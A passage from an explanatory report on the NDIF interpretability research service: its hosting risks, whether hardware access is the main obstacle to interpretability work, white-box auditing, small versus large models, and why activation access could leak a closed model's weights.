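Depending on one service is also risky. The New England Research Cloud, which hosted NDIF's web front end when the 2025 paper came out, scheduled a maintenance shutdown of up to a week in June 2026. If it still hosted the front end then, researchers may have lost access even while the GPUs in Illinois were running.

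### Whether access is the main obstacle

When Northeastern announced the grant, Guha said NDIF was needed because large models require hardware that most labs cannot afford, and because researchers who study a model's internals must run it very differently from a commercial service. Discussing DeltaAI in 2024, Volodymyr Kindratenko of NCSA similarly said that most academic researchers could not work with models of hundreds of billions of parameters.

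Guha's first reason is now somewhat weaker. Besides NRP and Jetstream, Argonne National Laboratory now has a shared inference service that runs partly on its Aurora supercomputer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). The second reason still applies, because ordinary inference services return a model's answers but not its activations.

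Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. The attribute lens, for example, often recovered the correct answer from GPT-J's hidden states after a falsehood in the prompt had led the model to answer wrongly. An auditor who saw only the output could not have told whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to use it. Even with internal access, an auditor may also need the training data, which an inference service does not supply.

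Small models remain a serious alternative for basic research. They need so little compute that researchers can do thousands of runs, and some come with checkpoints from throughout training. Yin and Steinhardt used such checkpoints to follow how attention heads develop. Recent models with about 30 billion parameters are far more capable than those of the same size in the 2024 survey.

However, the contrast the same study found between two kinds of attention head grew with model size, which is a reason not to rely on small models alone. NDIF recommends a sensible compromise, which is to develop a method on a small model locally and then run the same code on a large one.

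Some obstacles to interpretability research have little to do with hardware. For example, a larger GPU cluster would not have made it easier to check the thousands of circuits that Marks and colleagues generated automatically. NDIF's builders have a strong case that access limits research on models above about 70 billion parameters, but the survey does not show that access is the main limit on interpretability overall.

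NDIF also cannot offer closed models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers keep the weights secret. Its builders think a company could adopt the same approach without giving the weights away. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, from Bau's lab, describes NNsight as a way to probe and customise a model "without taking custody of the weights".

This would be harder than it sounds, because activations can reveal weights. Suppose a user records the inputs and outputs of a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs and those of $Y$ the outputs, then

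$$Y = WX, \qquad \text{so} \quad W = YX^{-1}$$

whenever $X$ is square and has an inverse. For a layer that takes in 8,192 numbers, 8,192 sufficiently different token positions would be enough, apart from rounding errors. A company would have to limit which activations users could save and how many. Researchers could still compute a logit difference on the server, but they might be unable to collect the large sets of activations needed to train a sparse autoencoder.
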